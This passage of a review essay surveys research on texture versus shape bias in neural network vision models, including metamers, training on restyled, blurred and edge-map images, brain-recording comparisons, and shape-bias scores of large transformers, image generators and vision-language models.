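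The experimenters accepted a metamer only if its activations were far closer to the photograph's than those of unrelated images, and the network gave it the same class as the photograph. They made metamers for five networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on larger collections, and asked two groups of 22 and 21 people to choose among 16 categories for each image. Metamers from early stages looked much like the photographs. In all ten networks, people recognized metamers less well from stage to stage and were near chance for the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks that had learned without labels gave similar results, so training with class labels doesn't explain the failure.

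Texture bias does not seem to explain why people struggle to recognise late-stage metamers. If a network's late layers recorded only texture, a metamer of a cat could lose its outline but should keep visible fur, a texture people recognise quite well. Visible fur would presumably have led people to choose animals more often, but Feather and colleagues found no reliable pattern in people's answers to the late-stage metamers. They also tested a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet, and the metamers from these networks were no easier to recognise than those from the standard networks.

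The comparison with texture synthesis helps to explain why. Gatys and colleagues produced convincing textures by matching statistics at many layers at once, including the lowest, which fix the fine detail. Feather and colleagues matched the activations at one stage and left the earlier stages free. Images can evidently match at a late stage while containing a huge variety of fine detail that neither a cat's outline nor its fur would produce.

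Other networks also failed to recognise most of the metamers that people failed to recognise. If all the networks were insensitive to the same differences, for example in the arrangement of textured patches, they should have recognised each other's metamers. Many of the differences that a network is insensitive to must therefore be specific to that network.

Feather and colleagues made metamers more recognisable by training networks on images with small changes calculated to cause errors, but people still recognised them less well than photographs. Greater resistance to such changes was not enough to predict more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted the changes equally well, but the one designed to lose less information when it shrinks its maps had much more recognisable metamers. All these metamers are very unlike the networks' training images, so the experiment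 shows more about which images a network fails to distinguish from photographs than about how it uses the cues in a normal photograph.

The metamer results suggest that networks may represent texture differently from how people see it. De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) compared the two more directly in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*. They used three algorithms to generate textures of different complexity from the same source images, and measured how a convolutional network and three vision transformers represented them. The transformers' representations resembled one another but not the convolutional network's, and they better predicted how well people recognised the textures. Because the study included only one convolutional network, it can't show whether convolution itself causes the difference. But *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional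 neural networks* (2026) reports a similar mismatch when texture is represented by Gram matrices. Convolutional networks that rank highly as models of biological vision don't have more human-like texture representations.

### Texture-like responses in the visual cortex

People easily notice when the parts of an object are in the wrong places, but are far less sensitive to the arrangement of features in a texture. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) found that responses in the brain regions selective for particular categories of object did not distinguish photographs of objects from synthesised images that contained similar features in a scrambled arrangement. This was unexpected because researchers widely believe that object perception depends on these regions.

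An earlier study, *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces* (Echavarria, Nasr and Tootell, 2016), found that surface texture affects activity in the lateral occipital cortex, an area known for responding more to objects than to other images. A statistical model of texture predicted that pictures with smooth surfaces would activate the area most strongly, whether or not they showed an object, and brain scans confirmed this. The area also responded more strongly to a face without freckles than to the same face with them. It may still respond to shape, since a smooth surface may simply make contours easier to see.

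*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* compares networks with recordings from neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-processing pathway. The animals saw objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. The researchers could read both shape and texture from the neurons' responses, but texture more accurately. They then used the responses to decide which of two pictures better matched a third, much as Tartaglini and colleagues did with network features. The responses grouped pictures by texture rather than shape, about as strongly as the networks' responses did.

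Networks' responses also predict people's brain activity when pictures contain only texture. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people while showing them pictures for a tenth of a second each. The pictures were 200 photographs, a version of each with the background removed, and a version with only synthetic texture. For people and for five networks, they calculated how much the responses to each pair of pictures differed, then tested how well the networks' differences predicted the people's. The prediction was best when people saw textures. When people saw the original photographs, network features computed from the textures predicted their brain activity almost as well as features computed from the photographs.

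Loke and colleagues conclude that networks predict brain activity largely because both are sensitive to texture, but their evidence is indirect. They synthesised the "textures" using only the first convolutional layer of VGG-19, whose units are three pixels across, so the images kept little beyond colour and very fine contrast. Such simple properties could explain much of the match between the networks and brain activity. The participants also viewed the pictures passively, without being asked to recognise objects.

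### Where recognition by shape could arise

If the visual cortex responds to objects partly as it responds to textures, people may still name the cat rather than the elephant because the cortex's responses contain enough shape information for another part of the brain to use, even though texture affects them more. Suppose ten neurons respond to an object, seven to its texture and three to its shape. Two pictures with the same texture would then produce more similar responses overall than two with the same shape, because they would match in seven neurons rather than three. But a later area that uses only the three shape neurons would sort the pictures by shape.

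The monkey recordings fit this account, because both shape and texture could be decoded from the responses. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* proposes further computation, perhaps in areas that receive the inferior temporal cortex's output. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues found that a new classifier could identify the shape from features that the network's own readout had classified by texture. On this view, people and networks may differ partly in how they use their features, even where the features are alike.

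People and networks can't differ only in how they use the same features, though, since people couldn't recognise the late-stage metamers of Feather and colleagues, which preserved a network's features almost perfectly. The findings of Jagadeesh and Gardner raise a further difficulty, because if a brain region really doesn't register how an object's parts are arranged, later areas would have to get the arrangement from elsewhere in the brain. But a brain scan pools the activity of very many neurons, so it could miss a difference carried by only a few.

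In *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, Jagadeesh (2022) suggests that the visual cortex supplies a varied set of features, and that attention and engagement in a task select and combine the ones a person needs. Responses could then be texture-like during passive viewing, while people could still recognize an object by its shape when they have to name it. This selection would have to work after only a brief look, because people in the cue-conflict experiments saw each picture for a fraction of a second.

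## What changes when the training or the architecture is changed

If ResNet-50 labels the cat with elephant skin "elephant", the cause could be the photographs in the training set, how the training program presented them, or convolution itself. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing the training or the architecture and measuring which cue the new network relies on.

### Repainting the training set

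Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks rely on texture because of the photographs they are trained on. Small patches are enough to classify much of ImageNet, so a network can do well without learning how the patches fit together. They built Stylized-ImageNet to make those patches much less useful. For each ImageNet photograph, a program picked one of 79,434 paintings at random and used AdaIN at full strength to give the photograph the painting's style. The photograph kept its original label. A tabby cat could get the surface of a watercolour or a thick oil painting, and so could a goldfish. The surface is therefore almost useless for predicting the class, while the larger contours mostly survive.

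The experimenters needed AdaIN for its speed, but using it also made the later test stricter, because the cue-conflict images were made with the slower style-transfer method. A network therefore couldn't do well on them just by learning artifacts specific to AdaIN.

The table gives top-five accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for BagNets, whose units cover only small patches.

| Network | Trained on photographs, tested on restyled pictures | Trained and tested on restyled pictures | Trained on restyled pictures, tested on photographs |
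|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The BagNet with the smallest patches, 9 pixels wide, gets 70.0% on ordinary photographs but only 10.0% on the restyled pictures of Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on them. Restyling evidently removes most of the information about the class in patches that small. With patches 33 pixels wide, a BagNet still gets 48.9%, probably because small contours survive the restyling. Texture is therefore nearly useless for classifying Stylized-ImageNet, but a network can still learn the task partly from local shape.

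ResNet-50 trained on photographs reached only 16.4% accuracy on restyled pictures, but after training on restyled pictures it reached 82.6% on photographs. The second figure may partly reflect earlier learning, because the experimenters started the restyled training from weights already trained on ImageNet. The smallest BagNet also started from such weights, but it kept very little of that learning, and its accuracy on photographs fell to 10.9%.

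Changing the training but not the architecture raised ResNet-50's shape-bias score on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. AlexNet and VGG-16 also shifted towards shape. Convolution therefore doesn't force a network to prefer texture when cues conflict.

When ResNet-50 was trained on restyled pictures instead of photographs, the proportion of ImageNet photographs for which its first answer was right fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both together brought it back to 74.6%, and further training on photographs alone raised it to 76.7%, 0.6 points above the standard network. That last network had also had many more rounds of training, which could explain the gain by itself.

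Geirhos and colleagues also used the networks for object detection, which means drawing a box around each object as well as naming it. They expected shape to help, because the correct box follows the object's outline. The detection score rose from 70.7 with the standard network to 74.0 with joint training and 75.1 after the further training on photographs. But the network trained only on restyled pictures, whose shape-bias score was 81%, scored 70.6 on detection, so a strong preference for shape was not enough to improve detection.

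### Shape bias and damaged images

Noise, rain and snow spoil fine surface detail more easily than outlines, so a network that relies on shape might recognise damaged pictures better. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with several distortions, including noise and reduced contrast, that were not in the networks' training data. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet recognised more of the distorted photographs than the standard one in almost every test, and its accuracy was often close to that of people.

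Blur was the exception. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges, which blur removes. The same weakness appeared on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of simulated damage to ImageNet photographs. For defocus blur, the error score was higher after restyled training (88.8) than after standard training (74.7). For Gaussian noise, it was lower after restyled training (71.2) than after standard training (79.8).

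Training on restyled pictures alone gave an average error score of 77.3 across all 15 kinds of image damage, no better than the standard network's 76.7. Training on photographs and restyled pictures together gave 69.3 and improved the results for 13 of the 15 kinds. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the gains in robustness to a representation based on shape.

Restyling, however, both makes texture uninformative and exposes the network to a far greater variety of surfaces. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) separated these effects by training networks on edge maps, which remove texture without adding any variety of style.

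Each network was a ResNet-18 trained on 20 ImageNet classes, first with one kind of altered picture and then with a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks ended up with about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs, so differences in accuracy on damaged ones don't come from a general loss of ability. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network named by shape and by texture, and its average accuracy on the 15 kinds of damage. The shape-bias scores are calculated from these counts.

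| Altered pictures used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape-bias score | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Restyled photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Restyled edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then restyled photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Restyled edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

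Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on damaged pictures. Adding painted styles to the edge maps raised that accuracy by almost ten points. The network most accurate on damaged pictures was trained on blends of restyled edge maps and photographs, but it gave fewer shape answers than any other network trained on altered pictures. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as those taken from paintings, which also suggests that variety is the important factor.

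Mummadi and colleagues measure shape bias by the number of shape answers, and by that measure training on edge maps produces more of it than training on restyled photographs. The shape-bias score reverses that order, with 75% for edge maps and 94% for restyled photographs, because the network trained on restyled photographs named the texture only twice. Both measures support their conclusion that a stronger shape bias does not necessarily make a network more robust. Training on edge maps raised the score from 22% to 75% without improving robustness, and the most robust network scored only 63%.

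Some of the extra shape answers came from style randomisation rather than edge maps. Mummadi and colleagues used this method to replace the mean and standard deviation of each feature map with random values during training, much as AdaIN replaces them with a painting's. Without it, the network trained on edge maps named the shape in 155 of 400 images, and the network trained on restyled photographs did so in 144. With it, the figures rose to 193 and 156.

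The findings held for 200 classes and for three other architectures, including ResNet-50. They show that a network can rely more on shape without becoming more robust, but they do not rule out that some kinds of reliance on shape help. A network that learns from thin edges may depend on the contours that noise and blur disrupt.

In another experiment, Mummadi and colleagues kept the filters of the network trained on ordinary photographs fixed and used restyled pictures to adjust only the scale and offset that its normalisation layers apply to each feature map. Shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400, and texture answers fell from 39 to 13 out of 100. The filters learned from photographs must therefore already have carried useful shape information that had little weight in the network's answers. This agrees with the finding that a new classifier can identify shape from the features of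 a network that classifies by texture.

### Cropping, colour and noise

The same photographs can be presented to a network in different ways during training. Most training programs crop each photograph at random every time they use it, which gives the network more variety. A crop can cover as little as 8% of the picture, so a crop of a cat's flank may show only fur, but the network is still trained to label it "cat". Hermann and colleagues, in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, suspected that random cropping makes networks rely on texture, because almost any crop of a cat includes some fur but many leave out its outline.

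Training with a fixed crop from the centre of each image, instead of random crops, raised the shape-bias score of all four architectures tested. ResNet-50 went from 19.5% to 28.4% and AlexNet from 28.2% to 37.5%. All four also lost accuracy on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 falling from 76.6% to 70.7%. Random cropping therefore helps a network classify photographs but also pushes it towards texture.

Hermann and colleagues then distorted the colours of the training photographs, blurred them or added noise, applying each change to half of the photographs. These changes resemble ordinary differences in lighting and focus. Of the individual changes, noise had the largest effect, raising the score to 30.7%. Rotating pictures by quarter turns had no effect. They also combined the changes, adding one at a time.

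| Training of ResNet-50 (changes accumulate) | Shape-bias score | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
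| Changes to 75% of photographs instead of 50% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as many rounds of training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the rise in the score did not come merely from a loss of texture answers. The network named one of the two cues in about 60% of images at the start and about 62% at the end. The final network also recognised more hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet classes (30.5%, up from 22.4%) and more pictures from Stylized-ImageNet (14.9%, up from 7.7%), but it still failed on most images in both sets.

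Colour distortion, blur and noise together nearly doubled the score and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Most of the accuracy loss came with the larger crops and the more frequent changes. The full combination reached a score of 62.2% and lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while training only on Stylized-ImageNet reached 81% and lowered it by about 16 points. Texture is therefore a good cue for classifying ImageNet itself, and a network that gives it less weight is usually less accurate there.

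The class labels are another possible cause, because telling dog breeds apart may reward attention to texture. Hermann and colleagues compared networks that learned their features with and without labels. A ResNet-50 that learned without labels to work out how far a picture had been rotated scored 32.3%, and one that learned to match differently altered versions of the same photograph, a method called SimCLR, scored 37.0%. The comparable network trained on labels scored 21.9%. But a network trained on labels with the same alterations as SimCLR scored 40.4%, so the alterations evidently mattered more than the absence of labels.

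This doesn't fully rule out the labels as a cause of the texture bias. Hermann and colleagues had to fit a new readout using ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including dog breeds, to classify images with the networks trained without labels. The readout could have favoured texture even if the features beneath it did not.

### Training on blurred pictures

People often see blurred images. Vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze, objects nearer or farther than the one in focus are blurred, and infants see poorly for their first months. Photographs in ImageNet are mostly sharp, so a network trained on them may be able to recognise objects from fine detail without learning their coarse form. Several groups have therefore tested whether training on blurred images makes networks use coarse form more.

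Two of these studies had quite different results. In both, the experimenters used Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The width of that average, σ, is measured in pixels.

In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023), Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida trained AlexNet on 40,517 photographs from the 16 familiar categories. They trained one version on sharp pictures only, another on pictures blurred with a σ of 4, and a third on an even mixture of the two. The mixture made the network about as tolerant of blur as people are. It raised the shape-bias score only slightly, and the score stayed far below that of people or of a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Training on blurred pictures alone raised the score more but made the network worse at classifying restyled photographs.

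A fourth version imitated an infant's improving eyesight. Its training pictures were strongly blurred at first, became sharper in steps, and were fully sharp for the last third of training. Earlier work on face recognition had found that this order produces lasting tolerance of blur. With objects, however, the network was barely more tolerant of blur than one that had seen only sharp pictures, and its shape-bias score rose least of the three. Changing the learning rate and the length of training didn't help. The network seems to have lost most of what it learned from the blurred pictures once fine detail became available.

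Yoshihara and colleagues also greyed out alternate squares of each photograph. This leaves the overall layout visible, and people still do well. The networks did poorly whether or not they had been trained on blurred images, so those that had learned to tolerate blur still did not use an object's layout as people do.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a weaker and a stronger level of blur. They based the weaker level on recordings of where people look while making a sandwich, ordering coffee or walking, and estimated how blurred the next thing people looked at would have been. At this level, about 69% of the training pictures stayed sharp, and most of the others had a σ of only 1. For the stronger level, they chose a σ of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 with equal probability,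 to reflect how vision becomes coarser away from the centre of gaze.

Training with weak blur moved the networks slightly towards shape in all 16 categories. Training with strong blur raised their shape-bias score to over 60%, still well below people's. It also made the networks more resistant to noise, compression and every form of blur tested, but not to reduced contrast or simulated weather. Jang and Tong describe the loss of performance as minimal.

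The amount of blur may partly explain the different results, since weak and strong blur also had different effects within Jang and Tong's study. But it is unlikely to be the only reason. Yoshihara and colleagues blurred half of their pictures with a σ of 4, much more than in Jang and Tong's weak condition, and when they repeated the experiment with 1,000 classes, the shape-bias score hardly changed. However, those networks could barely identify either the shape or the texture in the conflict images, so their scores are uninformative.

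The studies also prepared their pictures differently. Yoshihara and colleagues cropped at random, which favours texture, according to Hermann and colleagues' results. Jang and Tong did not list cropping among their alterations. They also turned all training pictures grey, which removes colour as an alternative cue. Because all their networks saw grey pictures, this can't explain the gap between those trained on sharp pictures and those trained on blurred ones, but it may have made blur more effective. Neither study varied cropping, colour and blur separately, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

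A network that scores higher after training on blurred images may still rely on parts of objects rather than whole objects. Jang and Tong mapped which parts of a conflict image contributed most to VGG-19's classification. After standard training, these were small patches of texture scattered over the image. After training with strong blur, they were the cap of a bottle and the head of a dog, which are more useful than scattered patches but are still only parts of objects.

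Changes in training can also affect robustness to blur and preference for shape differently. Training on Stylized-ImageNet gave ResNet-50 a much higher shape-bias score but made it worse at recognising defocused pictures. Mixed training gave AlexNet a tolerance of blur similar to people's but raised its shape-bias score only slightly.

### Why texture wins when either cue would do

All these experiments change which cue is useful or visible during training. They don't explain why a network would rely on texture when both cues are equally useful. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, studied this with artificial pictures in which they could control both cues exactly.

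In one of Jarvers and Neumann's four image sets, each picture showed a rectangle on a grey background. The rectangles in the first class were horizontal and either red or blue, and those in the second were vertical and either green or magenta. A network could get every answer right from orientation alone or from colour alone. Another set used slanted stripes in place of colour, and the other two used the letters L and T in place of the rectangles. To see what a network had learned, they tested it on shapes without the colour or stripes, on colours or stripes without the shapes, and on pictures that combined the shapes of one class with the colours or stripes of the other.

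VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two transformers, all trained from scratch, learned the task perfectly but made almost no use of shape. They scored at or barely above chance on grey shapes and were almost perfect on colours and stripes. When the cues conflicted, they classified by colour or texture nearly every time. Most of the smaller networks behaved similarly.

The networks may be unable to learn these shapes, or they may be able to but rely on easier cues instead. To test this, Jarvers and Neumann trained the networks on grey shapes only. Some architectures failed, which suggests a defect in their design. Three small convolutional networks got nearly everything right. Two of those three had almost entirely ignored the same shapes when colour or stripes were available, so the second explanation fits them.

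But why is the other route easier? In each step of training, the program works out a correction to the weights for every picture in a small batch and adds the corrections together. A correction that helps with one picture changes the answers to others too. For a network with output f, the size of this side effect on a picture x′ of learning from a picture x depends on

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for x. If the two lists are similar, learning from one picture also changes the answer to the other. Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel.

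Suppose a batch contains three red horizontal rectangles. If each raises the same weight for "red" by one, that weight rises by three, but if each needs a different weight to register its shape, those weights rise by only one each. After one step the network already favours colour. After many steps it classifies every picture correctly by colour, which leaves little error from which it could learn shape.

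Jarvers and Neumann found that pictures with strongly linked answers tended to belong to the same class in networks sensitive to colour or texture, but not in networks sensitive to shape. When they reduced the agreement between the corrections that favour colour and texture, networks learned to classify by shape. This is better evidence than the grouping alone, because they changed the supposed cause and found the expected effect. The cause they identified lies in the learning procedure, although the architecture influences which pictures the procedure links. The experiments used only very simple objects, so it is uncertain how much of the bias on ImageNet has the same origin.

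### Whether convolution is to blame

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that convolutional networks fail to see shape because of their architecture, and that neither more data nor altered photographs will fix this. The paper grew out of a similar experiment with artificial pictures. Kayyam works at BrainChip, a chip company.

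Kayyam trained a convolutional network, a transformer, a multilayer perceptron and a sparse convolutional network ten times each on 5,000 pictures, all 28 pixels wide. A multilayer perceptron connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer, with no small filters. In the sparse network, only some units can be active. Each picture showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, in a random place and size. The shape or the texture alone was again enough to solve the task.

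All the networks were almost perfect when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, their predictions followed the texture, so accuracy collapsed. The networks also did better on texture without shape than on shape without texture. He infers that setting cues in conflict and removing a cue lead to the same conclusion when the pictures are simple enough, and that earlier disagreements came from flawed pictures. The abstract, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, adds that apparent evidence of shape bias usually reflects sensitivity to fragments of contour rather than to the structure of the whole object.

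His explanation is that a network's small filters respond to fine local patterns, so it can use texture from its first layers but needs many layers to assemble an outline. Pooling then discards some of the exact positions that the outline depends on. In his view, altering the training photographs may change the answers but leave this mechanism in place, so the bias returns when the test pictures change again.

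The experiment gives little evidence that convolution causes the preference for texture. The multilayer perceptron has neither small filters nor pooling, yet it too did better on texture alone than on shape alone. So did the transformer, which can relate distant patches from its first layer, although it begins by cutting the picture into patches. If networks with and without convolution show the same preference, the cause is more likely something they share, such as the pictures or the way they learn. Jarvers and Neumann's results, from a similar mixture of architectures, also suggest this.

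Texture may be the easier cue in these pictures. At a size of 28 pixels, a square and a circle differ mainly at the corners, while stripes and dots differ all over the object. To test texture alone without giving away a shape, Kayyam also filled the entire picture with the pattern. That gives a network far more texture than it had in training, and Wolff and Wolff found that networks tend to follow whichever feature covers more pixels.

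Hermann and colleagues made shape and texture more alike by using large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of many small S's. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small ones. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training. Convolutional networks can evidently learn an arrangement of parts when the labels require it. In a separate comparison, they replaced every convolution in ResNet-50 with attention. Its shape-bias score was 20.2%, close to the ordinary version's 23.2%. The attention covered a window only seven positions wide, so it was about as local as a convolutional filter. The result is therefore evidence against convolution in particular as the cause of the low shape bias, but not against local processing.

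Kayyam has better evidence for his claim that a network's answers can change without a change in how it processes images. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raises the shape-bias score, but it did not make metamers more recognisable to people, and Wen and colleagues found that the resulting network was worse than the standard one at picking out an intact photograph. His stronger claim, that only a new architecture can help, goes beyond this evidence. Burgert and colleagues tested two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, and the one trained with the modern recipe depended much less on local shape.

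His proposed remedies include networks with feedback and recurrent connections, which pass information back to earlier layers or around within a layer and might join pieces of contour into a whole. The simple versions tested so far have helped little. CORnet-R and CORnet-S, two recurrent networks modelled on the primate visual system, scored 36.7% and 20.3% for shape bias in Hermann and colleagues' tests. Jang and Tong found that CORnet-S gained no more from training on blurred images than a network of similar depth without recurrence, and Jarvers and Neumann's small recurrent network ignored shape, as most of the others did. None of these networks was designed specifically to group contours, so the idea remains largely untested.

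Sparsity looked more promising. With the same data and training, Kayyam's sparse network was clearly more accurate than the ordinary convolutional one on conflicting cues and on shape alone. Jarvers and Neumann got a similar result with a network in which neighbouring positions compete, which silences uniform areas and leaves distinctive points active. After training on coloured rectangles, it classified 86.5% of the grey ones correctly and followed shape in 68.6% of the conflicts. With striped rectangles, it followed shape in only 34.4%. Kayyam's sparse network also had limits, losing its advantage when he put textures on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. He takes this to mean that suppressing local activity is not the same as building a representation of the whole shape.

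## Comparisons across many models and image domains

The training experiments changed one thing about a network and measured the effect. Other studies compare finished models, sometimes dozens at once, without changing them, so they can show associations but not causes. If larger models have higher shape-bias scores, size may not be the reason, because larger models have usually also been trained on more images, with different labels and for longer. Comparisons can still show whether the findings about ResNet-50 hold for later systems, and whether models with high shape-bias scores are also better at something else.

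### Shape-bias scores from AlexNet to image generators

The four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2018 had shape-bias scores between 17% and 43%. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports a higher score for a vision transformer than for traditional convolutional networks. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) describes ViT-22B, a vision transformer with over five times as many weights as any before it. After training on about four billion images labelled with 30,000 classes, and further training on ImageNet, it had a shape-bias score of 87%.

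Text-to-image models scored higher still in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023). These models normally generate a picture from a description, but a program can also use them to classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. With the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the program adds noise to the picture, has the model predict that noise once for each class name, and chooses the name that gives the best prediction. Parti generates a picture piece by piece, so the program instead calculates how probable the picture's pieces are under each name.

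The table also includes vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Their scores come from Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*

| Observer | How it chooses a class | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Readout trained on ImageNet | 22% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Class name closest to the picture | about 60% |
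| Vision-language models | Answer to a multiple-choice question | 53–74% |
| ViT-22B | Readout trained on ImageNet | 87% |
| Parti | Class name that best fits the picture | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion | Class name that best fits the picture | 93% |
| Imagen | Class name that best fits the picture | 99% |
| People | Click on an icon | 96% |

ViT-22B is larger than the three image generators and was trained on more data, so model size and quantity of data can't explain why the generators scored higher. They may have done so because a model has to get a cat's layout right to generate a convincing cat. Noise could also contribute, since it hides fine texture more than outlines, and Hermann and colleagues found that training with noise raised ResNet-50's score. But Parti, whose method adds no noise, still scored 92%.

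Individual people scored between 92% and 99%, so all three generators fall within the human range. But the score doesn't measure how often the generators recognise a shape, and a high score doesn't guarantee human-like errors. Dehghani and colleagues trained three versions of ViT-22B on ImageNet at different resolutions, and the version that scored 87% didn't make the most human-like errors.

### Moving the answer with words

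Most vision-language models connect an existing image model, often CLIP, to a language model that turns the image model's output into text. Gavrikov and colleagues showed these models the cue-conflict images with the question "Which option best describes the image?" and listed the 16 categories as lettered options. In a separate test, they had the models briefly describe each image, and a program matched the description to the nearest category.

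The average score was 61.6% with the question and 63.9% with descriptions. With the question, the models named either the shape or the texture in 78.9% of the pictures on average. The equivalent figure for people works out at about 81%, but the models chose texture more often. Multiplying the averages gives shape answers in roughly 49% of pictures and texture answers in 30%, compared with 78% and 3% for people.

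Gavrikov and colleagues also compared eleven of these systems with their image models alone. The systems scored from 9.5 percentage points below their image models to 7.4 points above them, but the difference was statistically significant for only four, so most stayed close to the image model's preference. The language model can still have some influence. Two versions of InstructBLIP have the same image model but different language models, and they scored 1.8 and 7.4 points above the image model.

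Gavrikov and colleagues tested whether a user can change the preference by asking for a particular cue, using instructions such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." They then had another language model repeatedly write new instructions, giving it the score and accuracy that the previous ones had produced. InternVL-Chat 1.1 scored between 49% and 72%, depending on the instructions, while the percentage of pictures in which it named either cue changed little. Handwritten requests for texture usually changed models' scores more than requests for shape, which often produced results similar to those of a neutral question.

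The search for instructions used the test pictures, so the same wording might have less effect on other pictures. Instructions also change people's answers only partly. Participants' score fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape and name the texture. But people often couldn't identify the textures in these pictures, so instructions may have a limited effect on them for a different reason.

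A model that prefers shape in these pictures does not necessarily prefer coarse structure in general. Gavrikov and colleagues made 1,200 pictures, each combining the coarse variation in brightness and colour from one object with the fine detail from another. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had named shape more often than texture when given the neutral question. But in the new pictures where it named one of the two objects, it named the one that supplied the coarse variation only 34.5% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a smaller model, was almost evenly divided at 52.4%. Changing the instructions moved these figures by only a few percentage points.

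The newest systems in the study included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. GPT-4V refused to answer about 10% of the questions, and 60% of its descriptions were too general to match any category. Several generations of multimodal models have followed, so these results may not apply to current systems.

### Comparing models on one cue at a time

All the shape-bias scores above come from the cue-conflict images, so flaws in those images could also distort comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues compared models on REFINED-BIAS, their own benchmark of single-cue pictures. A program makes each shape picture by isolating the object, blurring the surface inside it and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. It makes each texture picture by cutting patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranging them. The benchmark has ten classes chosen for their shape and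 ten chosen for their texture.

Kim and colleagues call a model's average of 1/r on the shape pictures, where r is again the rank of the correct class, its sensitivity to shape. Suppose a network ranks the correct class first for one picture, fourth for another and hundredth for a third. Its sensitivity is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/100) / 3 = 0.42

Ordinary accuracy would be 33% and would treat fourth place and hundredth place alike. With S for sensitivity to shape and T for sensitivity to texture, Kim and colleagues calculate

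shape preference = S / (S + T)

and texture preference is one minus this value.

For an ordinary ResNet-50, the paper reports a texture preference of 0.49 on the new pictures and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images, although the values in its tables give 0.50 and 0.78. Either way, the model's strong preference for texture disappears when each picture contains only one cue.

ResNet-50's score of 0.50 doesn't show that it has no preference when cues conflict. People named 99% of the new shapes and 87% of the new textures correctly. The formula turns these percentages into a shape preference of 0.53, close to ResNet-50's, although people overwhelmingly chose shape when the cues conflicted. The comparison is rough, because people chose from a short list and their figures are accuracies instead of reciprocal ranks. But it suggests that the new "preference" mainly measures how well an observer recognises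 one set of pictures compared with the other.

Reporting the sensitivities separately is more informative. Kim and colleagues tested 32 ResNet-50 networks, each trained differently on ImageNet, and the table shows five of them. The two modern recipes blend photographs during training, among other changes. PRIME distorts the training photographs in several ways.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape-bias score on cue-conflict images |
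|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Modern recipe A1 | 80.1% | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| Modern recipe V2 | 80.3% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 19% |
| PRIME | 76.9% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 34% |
| Photographs and Stylized-ImageNet | 74.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |

The modern recipes greatly improved shape recognition and also improved texture recognition, but the shape-bias score fell slightly, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed both improvements.

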